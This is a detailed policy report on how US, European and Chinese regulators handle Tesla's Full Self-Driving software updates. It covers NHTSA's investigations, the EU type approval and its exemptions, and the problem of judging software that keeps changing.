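The list of four situations was still more useful to drivers than most release notes, because it told them where the car had been making mistakes. A driver who read it in February, in the news or on NHTSA's website, knew to watch the car at yellow lights and in turn-only lanes. The letter was due two months later, possibly after the update, when drivers most needed to know whether the problem had been fixed.

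### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigations usually start with a preliminary evaluation. If the evidence is serious enough, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which involves deeper technical testing. This stage typically takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Marquette (2026) writes in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* that if NHTSA finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, a panel considers whether to force a recall.

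NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility has reached its second stage. It began on 17 October 2024 as PE24031, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA already planned in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) to examine any updates that affected how FSD performed in such conditions.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million, partly because it includes two more model years. The number of crashes had risen to nine, the number of deaths was still one, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents.

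The alleged defect lies in software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the software in a 2021 update, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software warned the driver immediately before impact or not at all. This matters for supervision because a driver who can see well through the windscreen may not realize that the sun is degrading the camera images.

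NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how Tesla responded to the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved version of the warning software the next day. Twenty-one months later, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released that version or which cars had it.

Tesla itself concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and even if it had, six crashes would remain. NHTSA is therefore concerned about the software "both as originally deployed and later updated".

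The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit of numerous crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the event. Late reports are a particular problem with software because if the agency hears about a crash after seven months, as it did with the fatal one, the version involved may no longer be in most cars.

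### NHTSA's questions about updates

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, many of them about changes between software versions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks which version of FSD each car was running when it crashed and whether two specific improvements were installed. One is "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it eliminates the effect of glare.

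NHTSA noticed that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure in its internal documents. The agency asked how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and how different versions compare. The answers could show whether Tesla knows before a release which situations a new version handles worse, something owners currently find out by driving.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but a driver who had learned to listen for the chime could then have taken silence to mean that the cameras were working well. NHTSA also wants to see any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

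NHTSA also asked Tesla how well customers' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what it can do, which is a question about calibration. The agency listed 15 public statements for Tesla to defend or correct, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believed those posts would have little reason to take over in fog.

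The agency also asked about trade-offs. Tesla has released updates to stop its cars from braking when nothing is there. If the software needs stronger evidence before it slows down, the car will probably brake less often for shadows, but it may also brake less often for a real car hidden by glare. An owner would notice the drop in false braking within a week and might trust the car more because of it, without any chance to notice that the car had become less likely to brake for real hazards.

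Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. As of early December 2026, the agency appears not to have announced a recall or closed the case. If the analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations by cars on FSD. Fourteen of these involved crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

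Most of the reports describe cars that entered a junction on a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely and then set off again while the light was still red. This failure is especially hard to supervise because the stop gives the driver good reason to think the car has detected the light, so the driver is likely to relax.

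Tesla usually says that the driver must watch the road and intervene, and NHTSA agrees that the driver remains fully responsible. But in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA says it will focus on whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come unexpectedly, leaving even an attentive driver no time to respond.

At 40 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in a second and a half. If it swerves across the centre line without warning and the driver needs that long to react and take the wheel, the car may already be in front of oncoming traffic. A driver who expected the swerve would need less time. Drivers' expectations depend on their experience with earlier versions of the software, so they are least prepared when an update makes the car worse at handling a familiar junction.

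Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. Tesla had already acted to fix it there by the time the investigation opened. This was clearly right, since people drove through the junction every day, but it meant that investigators could no longer watch current cars make the mistake there. The fix may have been specific to that junction, in which case drivers could not infer from it how their cars would behave at similar junctions.

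By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports, 38% more than when it opened the investigation. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for the FSD version, overall software version and map data version for each incident. A change in map data could alter how a car behaves at a junction even if the FSD version stays the same.

NHTSA also wants Tesla to describe every relevant change it has made, the reason for it, and the software versions before and after. For each change, Tesla must give the expected or actual drop in violations and say whether it will file a recall and, if not, explain why, as it had to for the emergency-light update in 2021.

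NHTSA asks how many days and miles each driver had used FSD before reporting an incident, which could show whether beginners or experienced users have more trouble. But it doesn't ask when the car installed the version involved. A driver with 20,000 miles on FSD might have had the new version for one day or three months. Tesla presumably has the installation dates, so NHTSA could easily add the question.

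### Slow answers and fast releases

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply to the December request. A week before that, it told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could review about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). For the most detailed questions, it expected to process only about ten incidents a week, so the 80 known reports alone would take eight weeks.

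Tesla complained that answering three large requests at once was unduly burdensome. The complaint has some merit, since NHTSA had asked for a lot of material and the deadline fell just after the Christmas holidays. NHTSA extended the deadline for most answers to 23 February, then granted further partial extensions on 20 February, 4 March and 20 March.

When the case opened, version 14 was only just reaching owners, so nearly all of the original 58 incidents must have involved version 13 or earlier. Version 14.3 arrived in April 2026 and version 15 in November, so the software in those incidents is now at least two major versions old. NHTSA appears not to have upgraded or closed the case, or obtained a recall, by early December 2026.

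The investigation can still be useful because the same kinds of failure may continue after an update. It also covers railway crossings. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account that in August a car on version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. One account can't show how common such failures are, but it suggests that at least some of the behaviour under investigation persisted in later versions.

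### The braking complaints that faded

NHTSA has also closed investigations after Tesla updated its software. The longest of these concerned phantom braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD reported that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Teslas in February 2022. Tesla released two updates that February and March to address the braking software. Reports of the problem fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation without a recall on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). It knew of no crashes and judged the danger to drivers to be low.

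The updates probably helped, since reports fell to three in six months among 695,000 cars. But NHTSA had received 314 complaints when it opened the case and 1,182 by the time it closed it. If the later yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, roughly 800 arrived between the opening and the end of 2023, mostly after the two updates. Either the updates fixed only part of the problem, or many owners reported old incidents late.

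Publicity affected the number of complaints. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with events such as the recall of version 10.3, the opening of the case and related news stories. After seeing the recall, one owner wrote to NHTSA (2021) on 2 November 2021 that a Model 3 without FSD had been braking for no reason "since day one". The agency counted this complaint in the braking investigation. As publicity faded, owners with the same problem may have stopped writing in. Others may have got used to pressing the accelerator, or stopped using cruise control.

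Complaints to NHTSA were also a small part of what owners reported. Tesla's records held 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many. Tesla's complaint data, broken down by software version, would be a much better test of whether the two updates worked.

In April 2026, the agency closed another case, on a feature that lets owners use a phone to move the car around a car park. It did so after six updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). Neither outcome contradicts the letter of October 2021, because NHTSA requires a recall only if an update mitigates an unreasonable risk. The agency also stressed that closing the braking case did not rule out a defect.

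### Judging software that keeps changing

When a regulator investigates a brake hose, it can test the same kind of hose as the one in the crashed car. With FSD, the manufacturer can always reply that it has since fixed the problem. Regulators should not treat a company worse for fixing faults quickly, so this is an excellent answer if true, but it is difficult to verify.

Suppose a fault has caused nine crashes in 18 months, an average of one every two months, and Tesla then releases a version meant to fix it. Three months without such a crash would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because there would be a 22% chance of that even if nothing had changed. Six months would be much better evidence, because the chance would be only 5%. By then, Tesla may well have released another version, and the count would have to start again.

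NHTSA defines the subject of its investigations as all versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), so releasing a new version doesn't put the software outside an investigation's scope. But the agency still has to decide whether the software people are using now has a defect, and crashes involving earlier versions are only indirect evidence of that, just as the miles an owner drove with an earlier version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

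People outside the agency have even less information. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in NHTSA's filings and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Unless a record includes the software version, owners can't tell whether the crash is relevant to their own car.

NHTSA could learn more from direct comparisons of software versions than from waiting for crashes. Tesla could run the old and new versions on recordings of the incidents under investigation, and on similar recordings that its engineers had not used to develop the fix. The unused recordings matter because a company can easily fix the cases a regulator has listed without fixing others like them. NHTSA took a first step in July 2026 by asking for existing comparisons between versions.

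A fix also has to last, and in the first two recalls Tesla promised to carry the remedy forward into all later software. That was simple when the remedy was to disable a feature or repair a link between two chips. It is harder when the remedy is to improve how the car responds to yellow lights, because Tesla has since replaced most of the relevant code with a neural network that it keeps retraining. Each new version could bring the old fault back, so Tesla would need to repeat the test every time.

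## Rules on updates and public testing in Europe and China

American regulators let Tesla decide when a version is ready, and they act on defects afterwards. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a driver assistance system before customers can use it. Dutch owners got FSD in April 2026, five and a half years after the first owners in the United States.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved FSD, describes the US system as self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their own cars meet the rules. European cars need type approval, which means an authority must confirm in advance that a type of vehicle or component complies. RDW adds that European Teslas run different software, so FSD in Europe is "NOT comparable" to FSD in the United States. An American owner's video of a new version is therefore weak evidence of how FSD will behave in a European driver's car.

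### What manufacturers must record and tell owners

UN Regulation 156 covers all kinds of software updates. It has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly produced vehicles since July 2024, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis.

For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether it affects anything the authority approved. The manufacturer must also confirm that it has tested the update adequately. Zastrow (2021) lists these duties in slides for the carmaker Stellantis. An identifier called the RXSWIN shows which approval-relevant software a car has.

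Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to judge first whether an update affects the approval, and to document that judgement. It doesn't require an authority to test every update. The judgement is easy for a new music app, which doesn't affect how the car drives, but much harder for a retrained neural network, which may still meet every written requirement but make left turns differently.

In the copy on the legal site Lexploria, the regulation also requires that the car's user be able to get information about an update, including its purpose, how long it takes, and "any changes implemented by the update on vehicle functions". According to Zastrow's slides, this information must be available before the update.

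This clause is broader than California's notice law, which applies only when an update adds a feature. It should also cover a change to an existing feature, and arguably a regression the manufacturer knows about. But the listed items don't include a comparison of how often the old and new versions fail, so a notice as vague as Tesla's release notes for version 15 might satisfy it. The regulation also requires only that the user be "able to be informed", not that anyone reads the information.

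Cars must be able to restore the previous software if an update fails to install properly. This requirement doesn't entitle drivers to go back to the old version if they find that the new one brakes badly.

### How Regulation 171 deals with overtrust

Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems such as FSD, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it "to always function correctly" and to supervise it less over time.

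The regulation therefore makes manufacturers partly responsible for overtrust. They must have strategies to avoid overreliance and take effective measures against foreseeable misuse. The system has to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, warn an inattentive driver, and eventually stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is thinking about something else.

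Drivers must get "sufficient information to enable the driver to supervise the assistance provided". Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* reports that manufacturers have to explain the system's limits by all available means, including in advertising and at dealerships. They also should not use marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. But UNECE admits that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material.

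European rules also require that the car's actions, including those caused by a failure, remain controllable for the driver, taking reaction time into account. NHTSA is examining much the same issue in a defect investigation of FSD, but in Europe the manufacturer must address it before release.

Authorities check compliance through audits of the manufacturer's documents and tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use. Regulation 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is on and either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off airbags or similar protection. A dangerous mistake that the driver catches just in time does not meet this definition, though the regulation has a broader category for other safety-related incidents.

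The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists proposals from April 2026 that would add processes for managing safety in use and clarify how to test the repeatability of software that doesn't follow fixed rules. Such software may handle the same test differently after retraining.

### Tesla's five exemptions

FSD doesn't comply with Regulation 171. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to show that its technology is at least as safe as the rules require.

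Tesla asked for five exemptions from an amended version of the regulation and gave evidence for each. In this table, every comparison with manual driving is with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| What Tesla wants FSD to do | Some of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres by itself on highways, without asking for hands on the wheel | 99% fewer minor collisions in lane changes than in manual driving |
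| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions in lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even when the driver seems inattentive or is getting a warning | A driver-monitoring warning came shortly before only 2.5% of lane changes |
| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving |
| Sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit traffic | In 98% of high-speed samples, no faster than the median of surrounding traffic |

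The first two exemptions apply only while the car can monitor the driver visually.

The third exemption bears most directly on supervision. In the original text of Regulation 171, the car may not start a manoeuvre while it is warning an inattentive driver. Tesla reports that 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America had a warning in the seven seconds before. That is a small share, but it amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes. Tesla also notes that these cars used the North American monitoring system, so European drivers may get a different number of warnings.

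Tesla also reports that over 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line, and concludes that FSD doesn't make drivers complacent. However, this result comes from engineering vehicles in Europe. Someone testing a car for work has good reason to check the mirror, and may behave differently from an owner in the second year of commuting with FSD.

The evidence for the fifth exemption shows that FSD mostly keeps pace with other traffic when it speeds, but not that this traffic was moving at a safe speed.

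### What the fleet comparison can show

Tesla's broadest evidence is its comparison of collision rates in North America. Tesla found 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, depending on the type of road.

As in Tesla's other comparisons, drivers chose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges it didn't control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It tells readers to treat the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates from a randomized experiment.

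Suppose that on one type of road, manual driving causes 1 major collision per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones, and FSD is equally safe in each. If drivers use FSD for 9 easy miles out of every 10, its rate is 1.3. If only half of their manual miles are easy, the manual rate is 2.5. FSD would then appear to have 48% fewer collisions without preventing any. These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller, but a gap in the range Tesla reports could in principle come entirely from drivers' choices about when to use FSD.

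Tesla's tests on fixed routes in European cities partly avoid this problem because Tesla chose the routes in advance. FSD passed all but about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests (98.9%). Tesla classed none of its fixed-route failures as safety-critical, but a Dutch driver would still benefit from knowing what happened in the roundabout tests that FSD didn't pass.

RDW says it relied on European data as well as Tesla's American figures. It compared test vehicles running FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without it, checked Tesla's statistics, and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. The work took over 18 months. This is far more scrutiny than any FSD version received from a US authority before release. But if trained staff drove most of the test vehicles, the comparison is less informative about ordinary owners.

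In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that most of the researchers Reuters consulted considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW, the Dutch regulator, denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

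RDW first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" when it announced the approval. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, calls the system "at least as safe". The second claim is closer to what Article 39 requires and less likely to encourage overtrust.

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD available in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Even with no incidents over that distance, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. RDW doesn't define "relevant", but it was probably not counting every collision, because Tesla's original Safety Score formula would predict about ten over that distance even for flawless drivers.

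### Which countries have approved FSD

RDW granted its approval on 10 April 2026, at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries can recognize it without waiting for a vote. *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (Shahan, 2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had done so by mid-June. *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Latvia became the tenth country with an approval in October and that Finland followed on 10 November.

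EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Prior (2026) counted 12 supporters in late November, after Italy's endorsement. The vote could take place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. If the proposal fails, the Dutch approval remains valid in the Netherlands, and RDW says other countries can still decide for themselves.

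The vote also affects other carmakers. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if the Commission authorizes FSD, it must then propose changes to Regulation 171. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the changes to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. ETSC objects that the committee makes this large policy decision in private.

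Under the Dutch approval, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. RDW says reading a newspaper is neither permitted nor possible, and the car temporarily locks out drivers who are persistently inattentive. RDW also made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

Before recognizing the approval, Traficom examined how drivers would regain control. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to reach for it, possibly while it is turning, and keep watching the traffic. That extra step could matter a great deal on a slippery road. Traficom also examined overtaking on winding two-way roads, where bends and hills can block the view. Tesla's manual warns that FSD doesn't work optimally on sharp curves, but it may still try to overtake there.

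### Does every new version need approval?

The first public example is a set of changes that Tesla requested and RDW approved on 3 November 2026. Drivers could previously let FSD exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla is cutting this to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the highest setting falls from 120 km/h to 88 km/h.

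The setting will also reset to zero whenever the car starts, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report on the decision. In Europe, FSD becomes "Tesla Assisted Driving" on the screen and in the manual. RDW assessed the changes, found no harmful effects on how the system drives, and concluded that the existing approval didn't need amending. It informed the nine other countries that had adopted the approval.

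An update can therefore need RDW's assessment without needing a new type approval. This example doesn't show how RDW would treat a retrained network like version 15. Lowering a speed setting clearly makes the car more cautious, and RDW can check the change quickly. Retraining could change how the car behaves at every junction, so the results of the original 1,000 test runs might no longer apply. If the manufacturer only had to show that the new network met the same written requirements, drivers could still encounter regressions in an approved system.

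The changes also show how much influence regulators have while a company still needs their approval. Germany had said it would vote for FSD if Tesla renamed it and limited the speed setting to 10%. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla had offered a new name by early October. A month later, Tesla had approval for both changes. By contrast, California's dispute over Tesla's marketing took nearly five years.

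### China's 2025 measures

Tesla lists China among the countries where FSD is available. On 28 February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars. It requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them, and to get approval first if an update changes a car's approved technical parameters. It also forbids exaggerated marketing and using updates to conceal defects.

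A month later, on 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier near roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said its driver assistance had been active at 116 km/h and had warned of an obstacle seconds before the impact. The driver took over too late to avoid the barrier.

On 16 April, the ministry summoned carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating. Accounts of the meeting also described an end to beta tests with large groups of customers and pressure to release fewer updates. Xiaomi and other carmakers replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in their marketing. Tesla had already dropped the name FSD in China in March. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems.

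Filing gives the authorities a record of each update, but it is a weaker check than testing the software. The effect of a ban on customer betas also depends on how "beta" is defined. Tesla removed "Beta" from FSD's name in 2024, but owners still discover faults in new versions. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a testing standard for every release, whatever the company calls it.

### Fewer surprises, slower fixes

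Prior approval probably means fewer surprises for drivers. Documenting and checking each release takes effort, so companies may release updates less often, giving drivers longer to learn each version. But each update may then contain more changes, leaving drivers with more to relearn at once. Some drivers may also take official approval as a sign that the car needs less supervision.

The main drawback of reviewing updates before release is that it delays fixes. In October 2021, Tesla began replacing the faulty version 10.3 within about two days. If an authority had needed a month to review the replacement, owners would have had to switch the system off or live with false braking. But a review might also have stopped version 10.3 from reaching them.

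According to the Dutch figures, cars with FSD covered about 360,000 kilometres a day between April and June. At that rate, if a fault caused one crash every 5 million kilometres, delaying its fix by 30 days would lead to about two extra crashes. Stopping an equally dangerous regression that would have gone unnoticed for 30 days would prevent about two. A month's review would therefore prevent as many crashes as it caused if it caught one such regression for every such fix it delayed. It would do better if regressions usually took longer to notice, and worse if the reviewers' tests tended to miss them.

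Regulators could let a manufacturer disable a feature, lower a speed limit or restore a previously approved version immediately, but require fuller tests for new abilities and retrained networks. The manufacturer would still have to tell owners about a restriction before their next drive, because even a restriction can surprise a driver, as the removal of the rolling stop did.

European drivers also depend on assessments they can't fully see. RDW says commercial secrecy limits what it can publish about its assessment, whereas NHTSA posts recall reports and many of its questions to manufacturers. ETSC has called for independent crash investigations with public findings. Such investigations would help drivers even where approval works well, because pre-approval tests can miss rare failures.
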